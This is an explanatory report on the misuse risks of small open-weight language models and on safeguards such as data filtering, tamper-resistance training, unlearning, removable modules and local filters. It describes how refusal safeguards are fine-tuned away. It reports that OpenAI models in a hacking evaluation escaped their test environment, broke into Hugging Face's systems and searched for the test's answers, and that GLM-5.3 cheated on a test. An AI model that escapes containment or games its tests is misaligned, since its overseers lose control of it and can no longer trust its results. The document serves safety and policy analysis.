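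The trial also leaves out people with training. A biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model might help them more, or they might not need it. The beginners also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would probably stop many of them before a model's advice mattered. Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggest that access to information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack.

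People who accept all of this can still disagree because the harm could be so large. Suppose that 100 people try to start a pandemic, that a model raises each one's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, and that a success kills a million people. The expected number of extra deaths is

100 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

No trial of 153 people could detect a change that small. But the 0.01 is a guess that nobody has evidence for, so the estimate is no more reliable than the guess. One could make the same calculation about a textbook or a video site.

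### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is stronger, but it concerns models that no laptop can run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The hardest of the short tasks usually need more than ten years' experience. The main network simulates a company with about 20 machines, and AISI thinks the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert 20 hours.

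| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

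AISI sums this up as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The last row falls outside that range, so the summary describes the best open model better than open models in general. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks and none of the networks had defenders trying to stop the attack. The models' safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek occasionally refused a request, but complied after it was repeated a few times.

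The gap has since narrowed further. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.2's successor for Anthropic and found that it could build a complete working attack on its own, as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview can. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 exploited known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference is well within chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four, Mythos Preview in six and GLM-5.2 in none. Four successes against none is weak evidence that the new model crossed a threshold, though the Chrome results also suggest that it did.

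Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM, so outside checks matter. Fasano and colleagues write that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that a later test by the security company Irregular had mixed results. The model completed some multi-stage attacks but also broke the test's instructions, and a score that includes cheating may overstate its skill.

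GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At 4 bits each, the weights take up 350 GB, which would fill the memory of eleven top gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* argues that running a version without refusals at a workable speed would take enormous computing power.

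Most people who want this ability will therefore have to rent it, which is cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models it compared them with. But the company that runs the server may be able to see what a renter is doing, or at least close their account. A well-funded group could avoid this by buying its own hardware. For now, an individual who wants the privacy of a local model has to accept a smaller, less capable one.

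Small models can be used in cyberattacks. The academic ransomware known as PromptLock used a 20-billion-parameter model. However, criminals can already buy ready-made ransomware, and attackers had long used automated tools to look for software flaws, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding such flaws, assuming that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 puts that assumption in doubt for the largest open models, but the assumption remains more plausible for a model that fits on a laptop.

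### Fraud, abusive images and vulnerable users

A small model can write a convincing scam message, but a closed assistant can too, and often will, because a fraudulent invoice looks like an ordinary one. For example, Claude posed as most of the people on one studio's fake dating apps until Anthropic banned the studio.

The studio could have run the same operation on local models without much hardware. Meta measured Muse Glimmer's speed on a MacBook at 23.7 tokens a second. At that speed, a model that didn't reason first could write a 200-token message every 8.4 seconds, or about 10,000 a day. The apps' personas sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day, so the studio would have needed about 17 such machines, plus some more for processing earlier messages. Local models therefore help fraudsters mainly by letting them avoid bans. The studio would still have needed a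 way to take payments and real people for the video calls, and either could have led to its discovery.

Abusive images are the clearest case of marginal risk. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women by 2020. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open image generators made the problem considerably worse, because anyone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and others can then use the result without any skill. The makers of closed generators can block such requests, but many open generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and those already published will keep working whatever safeguards future models have.

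The 2024 analysis already cited several real incidents, and the Internet Watch Foundation's figures on child abuse material have risen since. For this harm, all the claims in the argument from missing safeguards hold for image generators as a group. They hold less well for each new generator, because someone who wants abuse images can use an old one. A small language model that only writes text adds nothing to this harm.

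Kapoor and colleagues' definition covers intentional misuse, so it doesn't fit harm to vulnerable users, who may not have meant to do anything dangerous. One can still use the formula by counting conversations instead of attempts, and conversations that end badly instead of successes.

The model needs no expert knowledge to do this kind of damage. A fluent reply that agrees with a desperate person may be enough, and even a model small enough to run on a phone can write one. Closed assistants' protections for people in crisis sometimes fail, as they did on the dating apps, but a local model has almost none, so the marginal risk is the difference between the two levels of protection.

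The risk also depends on how many people are exposed. Installing a local model takes some effort, so local models have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and those users are probably more technical. That would change if companies built small models into companion apps, because a teenager could use one without knowing it runs on the phone. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how often conversations of each kind end badly.

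### Whether large models' abilities will reach laptops

Even if small models add little hacking ability today, they could add more next year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an open-weight model came close to it in August. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a gaming card lag the best models by 6 to 12 months. If the same lag applied to hacking, ability similar to Mythos Preview's would reach home computers between October 2026 and April 2027.

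There are reasons to doubt that schedule. Even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 0% on the harder Anthropic test. In CAISI's results on ExploitBench, a benchmark of Chrome flaws that also gives credit for partial progress, it scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Small models also do worst on long jobs, and these jobs are very long. In one test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 called Flash combined known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, which Tom's Hardware estimates would buy 100 to 300 million tokens. A MacBook writing 23.7 tokens a second would need 49 days to write 100 million. Much of the total is text that the model reads, which is faster, but an attack that takes eight hours on a data-centre machine could still take many days at home.

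But Kimi K3 is four times the size of GLM-5.3 and did worse, so parameter count doesn't set a firm limit. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which scored zero on the harder test two months earlier, so Zhipu AI apparently got the improvement from further training alone. Imitation worked best for narrow skills in the 2023 experiments, and exploiting software flaws is a fairly narrow skill, so a developer might be able to teach some of it to a much smaller model.

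A weak model that is already public is only partly reassuring, because somebody may later find a better way to train it. When a maker tests a small model before release and finds no dangerous ability, the result applies only to the model as it was tested.

The time gap between closed and open models also helps defenders. AISI describes it as a period in which organisations can prepare, and Fasano and colleagues report that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If those partners fix the flaws, the same ability will be less useful to a criminal who gets it on a laptop a year later, though it would still work against the many devices whose owners never install updates.

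### Defenders and attackers

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need them too, as more than 70 companies did in a public letter in July 2026. The best example comes from the same month, when Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Kumari in *Decoded*, the agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes such uploads. It then stole credentials and moved through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend.

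Hugging Face's security team had to analyze more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, SC Media reports. It first sent the logs to leading closed models through their paid interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and worked out what had happened and which credentials the agent had touched. It says that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

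The disclosure also included the line "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own closed models, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the incident arose while it was evaluating them. According to Kumari, the company had switched off some safeguards for a hacking test, and the models escaped from the test environment and searched for the test's answers. The case supports the claim that defenders need models that won't refuse their requests, but it isn't evidence about what criminals do with open models.

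It also provides little evidence about small models, because GLM-5.2 needs a server. The team might never have needed another model if a closed provider had checked in advance that Hugging Face was a genuine defender and loosened the filters for its account. But this would require the provider to approve everyone who might be attacked, including small firms that have never thought about it. The credentials would also have gone to an outside company.

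Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the general claim that wide access favours defenders, and his main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He wants each model tested before release to settle the question.

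The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of defence. A company that finds a flaw in its software can write one fix and send it to every customer the same week, so a model that finds flaws faster speeds up the slowest part. Defenders can also run the model on their own code before an attacker sees it. With a new virus, the slow part is testing a vaccine, manufacturing it and getting it to billions of people, and a chatbot on everyone's laptop does little to speed that up. But Amodei's example requires a model capable enough to help with the attack, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives only weak evidence that the models of mid-2025 helped beginners at all.

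Wide access to small models can help the targets of fraud, who could ask a local model whether a suspicious message looks like a scam without sending their correspondence to a company. But a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image gains nothing from being able to run the image generator too.

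## Technical safeguards that can travel with the model

Refusal training, the main safeguard built into small models, changes only what a model tends to write. Removing the refusals is easy because the facts behind a refused answer are still in the weights, and the model doesn't have to learn anything new. Several research groups have therefore tried to build models that never learn the dangerous facts, or that are hard to retrain. Most of them worked with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results apply to laptop models more directly than the evidence on hacking does.

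### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The simplest idea is to keep a model from ever reading about a dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without material related to biological weapons. Checking every document closely would cost too much, so they filtered in steps:

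1. A language model drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject.
2. A simple program searched all the training text for those words. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, which the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to discard.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two keywords, which removed 8.4% of the main training text, including a lot of harmless biology.

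The researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance level on this version. They showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common sense.

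The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps (single adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't give them that knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activations on dangerous topics. This matters for local models because many people fine-tune them for innocent reasons and then share the result.

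Ten thousand steps is still not much work. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at roughly $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands, but argue that getting good training text is harder. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000, although that also covered chemical weapons and hacking. Text about real weapons would be harder to collect. Their argument seems right, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. Someone who already has a library of expert documents may also not gain much from a small model.

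Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text that the user supplies. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, and a local model with web search could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. They point out that a person who can search for the material doesn't need the model to find it. A beginner might still want the model's help to understand it.

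A more basic limit is that filtering removes facts but not tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, filtering could reduce the risk in biology, where there is little evidence so far that models help beginners, but it would do almost nothing about fraud or harm to vulnerable users, where a fluent reply is enough to do damage.

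Filtering training data does not always work in biology either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because companies rarely publish how much text they removed. The paper concludes that filtering works best on whole fields of science and less well on narrow topics. It is uncertain how well filtering works on hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

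Only a company that trains a model from scratch can filter this way. A student model built on an existing Llama or Qwen model inherits whatever that model learned in training.

### Training a model to resist retraining

If a model has already learned dangerous facts, its maker can try to make them hard to recover. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known method, TAR, which has two stages:

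1. Unlearning. Training pushes the model's internal activations on dangerous text towards random values, so that it writes nonsense on that subject, while trying to preserve its other abilities.
2. Rehearsed attacks. The trainer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, then adjusts the original weights so that the dangerous knowledge stays hidden even afterwards.

The TAR paper claimed that the safeguard withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested it against 28 attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of those attacks on the published 8-billion-parameter model. The original paper had reported that two of them failed completely and one partly succeeded, raising the model's score on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. Qi's team ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack raised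 the score above 60%, close to the model's score before it had any safeguard.

An attacker needs only one success, as with reworded requests, so a single test can be very misleading. Small changes to the training setup made the attacks even more reliable. The knowledge was still in the weights, and the defence seems to have worked partly by making retraining unstable. Another method, RepNoise, did no better. Its developers had reported that a 7-billion-parameter model kept refusing over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi's team presented the examples in random order, some runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

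TAR also damaged the model, as these results for its updated version show.

| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful compliance (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful compliance (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The protected model often wrote gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The perplexity of its answers to such questions, measured with an older model, rose from 3.8 to 16.4. The last two rows of the table may be the most worrying for an ordinary user, because they show that the model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests unrelated to the weapons knowledge TAR was meant to hide. The extra training may have weakened its refusals.

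Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such safeguards are hopeless, but they want developers to say exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, as makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A modest safeguard could still help people who fine-tune a model without meaning to weaken it.

Later work is still cautious. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, calls the methods promising but early-stage. *TamperTest*, a benchmark, tests a model throughout retraining and combines the results into one score. That should make comparisons fairer, because testing only at the end can give the same result for a safeguard that fails after 50 steps and one that fails after 5,000.

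### Unlearning followed by distillation

Distilled models tend not to inherit their teacher's refusals. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used the same effect to remove dangerous skills, because a model can appear to have forgotten something that is still in its weights.

Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and an identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean, but it recovered the language quickly when they retrained it on Korean text. A model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model picked up Korean much more slowly, taking about as long as the English-only model did. The researchers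 got the same result in arithmetic, when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

A developer with a finished model doesn't normally have a version trained without the unwanted material for a student to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the model and distilled the result into a student with random weights. This made relearning much slower than unlearning alone did, and in some cases almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. The developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it. The student's resistance to relearning depends on how good the unlearning is. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. A weaker method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the resulting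 student resisted relearning less well.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. To save computation, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They changed every weight like this:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

In one comparison, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 would give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. A larger α destroys more of the old model, which makes the forgetting more durable, but the repair then takes more computation. At the method's strongest setting, the forgetting was as durable as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80% of the computation.

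The most realistic test used Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and the researchers simply shrank every weight to three quarters of its value. After repair, the model relearned hazardous biology and hacking more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train the model.

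This method suits small models because many companies already distil them from larger ones, and applying unlearning to the larger model first would cost them little extra. But the small model has to start from random or badly damaged weights, whereas DeepSeek built its distilled models on existing Llama and Qwen models.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces a single model without the knowledge, so a company that also wants a full version for approved laboratories has to train a second one, which is very expensive for a leading model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM for getting both versions from one training run. The researchers work at AE Studio, at Anthropic and independently.

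Language models are built from layers, and part of each layer is a large block of weights that holds much of what the model knows. GRAM leaves this core block in place and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive field:

output = core(input) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

Here mᵢ is 1 when module i is on and 0 when it is off. Training then works like this:

- On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
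- On ordinary text, training updates the core. Now and then it also turns on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
- Before publishing the weights, the developer deletes the virology module.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and 160 million tokens from four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The researchers scored each version by its compute ratio. A model that predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 40% of the way through training has a compute ratio of 0.4 for virology.

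GRAM did about as well as filtering at both keeping and removing knowledge, and it needed one training run to produce the five versions the researchers compared, where filtering needed five. When only half the text had correct labels, GRAM did much better, with a ratio of 0.60 for the removed fields against 0.85 for filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through as ordinary text, while GRAM's virology module seems to absorb much of it, having already specialised in the subject. A ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the virology remains, because a model can predict many of the words in a scientific paper just from general patterns in English.

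Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both filtering and GRAM, the larger the model, the further the version without the sensitive material fell behind an ordinary model on the removed fields. This is encouraging, because a safeguard that works only on tiny models would be of little use. But they ran the two largest sizes only once, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they answered questions.

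The retraining test was also gentle, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the *Deep Ignorance* test. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. If a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, as hacking does with programming, it may be impossible to remove one without damaging the other.

GRAM has to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) proposes REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models such as the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The developer adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them, removes them before release, and then uses a light form of unlearning on any that remains. That last step could be a weak point, because fine-tuning can usually reverse unlearning.

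### Testing the worst case before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a maker has to judge before release what other people could modify the model to do. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used the company's own advanced training methods, which most attackers wouldn't have.

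The altered model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety rules require stronger safeguards, in either biological and chemical risk or hacking. OpenAI also checked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of its tests. This comparison covers the marginal risk of one release, but not of a series of releases.

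OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and had its own advisory group review them, so accepting the result means trusting the company. The tests date from August 2025. OpenAI didn't report the same tests on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version that fits on a laptop, but that model is presumably less capable, so the result should apply to it too.

Few other companies publish anything similar. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose maker reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers test their open models thoroughly with the safeguards removed, and noted that Meta generally gave no figures for its Llama models' dangerous capabilities.

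Most such tests cover only fine-tuning, but quantisation and other changes can also weaken a model's safeguards. Most people who run models locally use a quantised copy, which may behave differently from the full-precision model that the maker tested. The maker could also test the 4-bit version, which would take little extra work for a small model.

Releasing a model in stages gives its maker more time to notice problems. The maker can first offer the model to a small group or through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Some researchers have proposed keeping part of the model on the maker's server permanently. Users would then need a connection for every reply, which defeats the purpose of a local model.

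### Filters that run beside the model

A closed assistant's filters run on the provider's servers, but a model's maker or an app can supply filters that run on the user's own machine. Several companies publish the weights of such filters. Meta's Llama Guard labels a message safe or unsafe and names the kind of harm. Google's ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a message breaks a given rule. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a middle category, "controversial", and one version checks a reply while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy the developer writes, so a school could supply its own rules.

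The table gives the memory each filter needs, using the same formula as for any other model. Actual files are somewhat larger.

| Filter | Sizes (parameters) | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 0.3, 2, 4 GB |
| Llama Guard | 1B, 8B, 12B | 0.5, 4, 6 GB |
| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B, 27B | 1, 4.5, 13.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 21B, about 120B | 10.5, 60 GB |

On a laptop that runs an 8-billion-parameter assistant in 4 GB of memory, the smallest filter increases memory use by less than a tenth, while an 8-billion-parameter filter doubles it. The filter also takes time, because it has to read everything the assistant reads and writes. It can still be worth using, since a guard model made a very small Llama much safer in the soft-prompt study.

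Makers measure their filters' mistakes on their own test sets, with their own definitions of harm. Even a fairly accurate filter produces many false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose that a school's pupils send 2,000 messages a day and 10 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 4% of the others gives

10 × 0.90 = 9 correct alarms

1,990 × 0.04 = 80 false alarms

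so only about one alarm in ten is right. A teacher who has to read 89 flagged messages a day may soon stop looking. A filter that checks one message at a time would also miss a scheme like the dating apps.

The main weakness of a filter is that whoever controls the computer can turn it off. Casper and colleagues call filters valuable to release with an open model but trivial for its users to disable. Filters are still useful because the person using a model often doesn't control the computer it runs on. A parent can install a filtered assistant on a child's account and keep the administrator password. A school or firm can run the model and filter on its own server, so that pupils or staff can reach the model only through the filter. These setups don't stop a teenager from downloading another app on an unmanaged phone, but they do protect people who aren't trying to get around the filter.

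Default app settings can protect people in the same way, since many people never open the settings menu. For example, Ollama refuses requests from other computers by default. When people change that setting, their machines can end up exposed, like those in the SentinelLABS scan. An app could also come with a small filter switched on, keep web search and file access off until the user allows them, and include a standing instruction for the model to give local helplines to someone in crisis. These defaults would take the maker little work, and users could change them.

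### Which methods help which users

Someone who wants protection, such as a parent or an office manager, will leave a safeguard in place. A curious person may reword a question or look for a setting, but won't spend days retraining a model. A determined person will do that or pay someone else to. But once a determined person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, a curious person can download it as easily as the original. So "curious" in the table means someone who uses the version the maker published.

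| Method | Someone who wants protection | Someone curious | Someone determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, including methods like SafeSteer | Helps | Helps until a reworded request gets through | Doesn't help |
| Filtering the training data | Helps on the filtered subjects only | Helps on those subjects, unless the person supplies the text | Adds cost, mainly for finding good training text |
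| Tamper-resistance training | May help against accidental damage, but can make the model worse | Hides some knowledge | Fails if the attacker tries a few times |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Helps on the removed subjects | Helps on those subjects | Slows relearning in tests on small models |
| Removable modules | Help on the removed subjects | Help on those subjects | Resist light retraining, with heavier retraining untested |
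| Worst-case testing | Helps if the maker acts on the results | Helps if the maker acts on the results | Helps only if the maker withholds a model that fails |
| Local filter | Helps, with some false alarms | Doesn't help unless someone else controls the machine | Doesn't help |
| Safe default settings | Help | Help until the person changes them | Don't help |

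## Who can still act after release: hosting sites, app makers and lawmakers

A determined person can remove the safeguards that come with a model. After that, control depends on whoever provides something the user still needs, such as the website hosting the files, the app or a server, and on the state, which can punish people for what they do. All of them have more power over a large model on rented machines than over a small one on a laptop.

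### The developer

A developer has the most control just before release, when it can still test the model, change it or withhold it. After release it can enforce its licence, but this helps mainly against identifiable companies with something to lose. Most small models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use a model for, so a developer would have little to enforce against a fraudster even if it found one. OpenAI attached a usage policy to gpt-oss but can't see who violates it.

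Staged release fails if anyone in the first group passes the files on. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the model behind Alpaca, only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Withdrawing a model doesn't work well either. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters, then took it down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded it uploaded it again.

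A downloaded model is an ordinary file. It doesn't contact its maker when it runs, so the maker can't count the copies, find them or switch them off. A small model is also easy to move. At 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB, or 32,000 megabits, so on a 100-megabit home connection the download takes

32,000 ÷ 100 = 320 seconds

and the file fits on a cheap memory stick. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB would take 31 hours.

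American labs want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, companies share little about distillation because they are unsure what the law lets competitors tell each other. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the safe harbour only to labs that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The models would then be checked before release, when the checks can still prevent harm.

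### Hosting sites

Most people find open models on Hugging Face, so its rules affect more users than any one maker's. Its content policy forbids sexual material involving minors and content meant to harass, among other things, and the company can hide a model, make users apply for access or disable downloads. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model of about 6 billion parameters that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously racist forum board. Hugging Face evidently doesn't treat a model's failure to refuse requests as a violation in itself, since it hosts thousands of models advertised as uncensored.

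A rule against every such model would also affect novelists and security testers who have lawful reasons to use one. A narrower rule could cover models whose makers advertise a criminal use, or image generators tuned to depict a real person. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned the second kind in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users then copied thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face. A ban on one site may therefore just move the files, unless the other big sites adopt it too.

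Removal also has to cover the repackaged copies, which outnumber the original modified models. Still, a rule that doesn't catch everything can deter people who are only mildly curious, because some of them give up when a search finds nothing.

### App makers and organisations that use a model

Ollama and LM Studio choose which models their programs offer first and which settings a new user gets. But both programs can open model files from elsewhere, and anyone who dislikes these choices can install another free program.

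App stores have more control on phones. Most iPhone users can install apps only through Apple's App Store, so Apple can stop most new installations of an app by removing it, including any companion app with a small model built in. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. The law applies regardless of the model's size. An app maker could try to comply using a model that runs on the phone, but the app would have to recognise such messages itself because no staff would see them.

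An organisation that offers a model to the public is also responsible for what it tells them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that runs a free model on its own server would have no provider to share the blame with, so it has a reason to add the filters and logs that the download lacks.

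### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 started a political fight over open weights. In July the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that the White House and Congress were weighing proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is on Microsoft's site and now has more than 200 signatories.

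The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, schools and start-ups use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task, and that competition between hosts lowers those prices. Customers also keep control of their data and don't depend on one provider. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the government to expand access to computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions". On distillation, they ask lawmakers to leave the ordinary technique alone and use targeted laws against unlawful extraction.

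Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. This could happen whether or not the weights are public, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little to stop such attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

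He asks for three other measures:

1. No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and stricter action against smuggling.
2. A crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese labs within months of American ones despite their having fewer chips.
3. Mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He supports industry proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also thinks China would have to take part, and that its own interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons might persuade it.

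Despite their public quarrel, both sides oppose a ban and want targeted action on illicit distillation. Amodei disputes the signatories' claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, as well as their claim about defenders. Neither side says much about models that run on a laptop, and Amodei's testing rule would presumably exempt nearly all of them.

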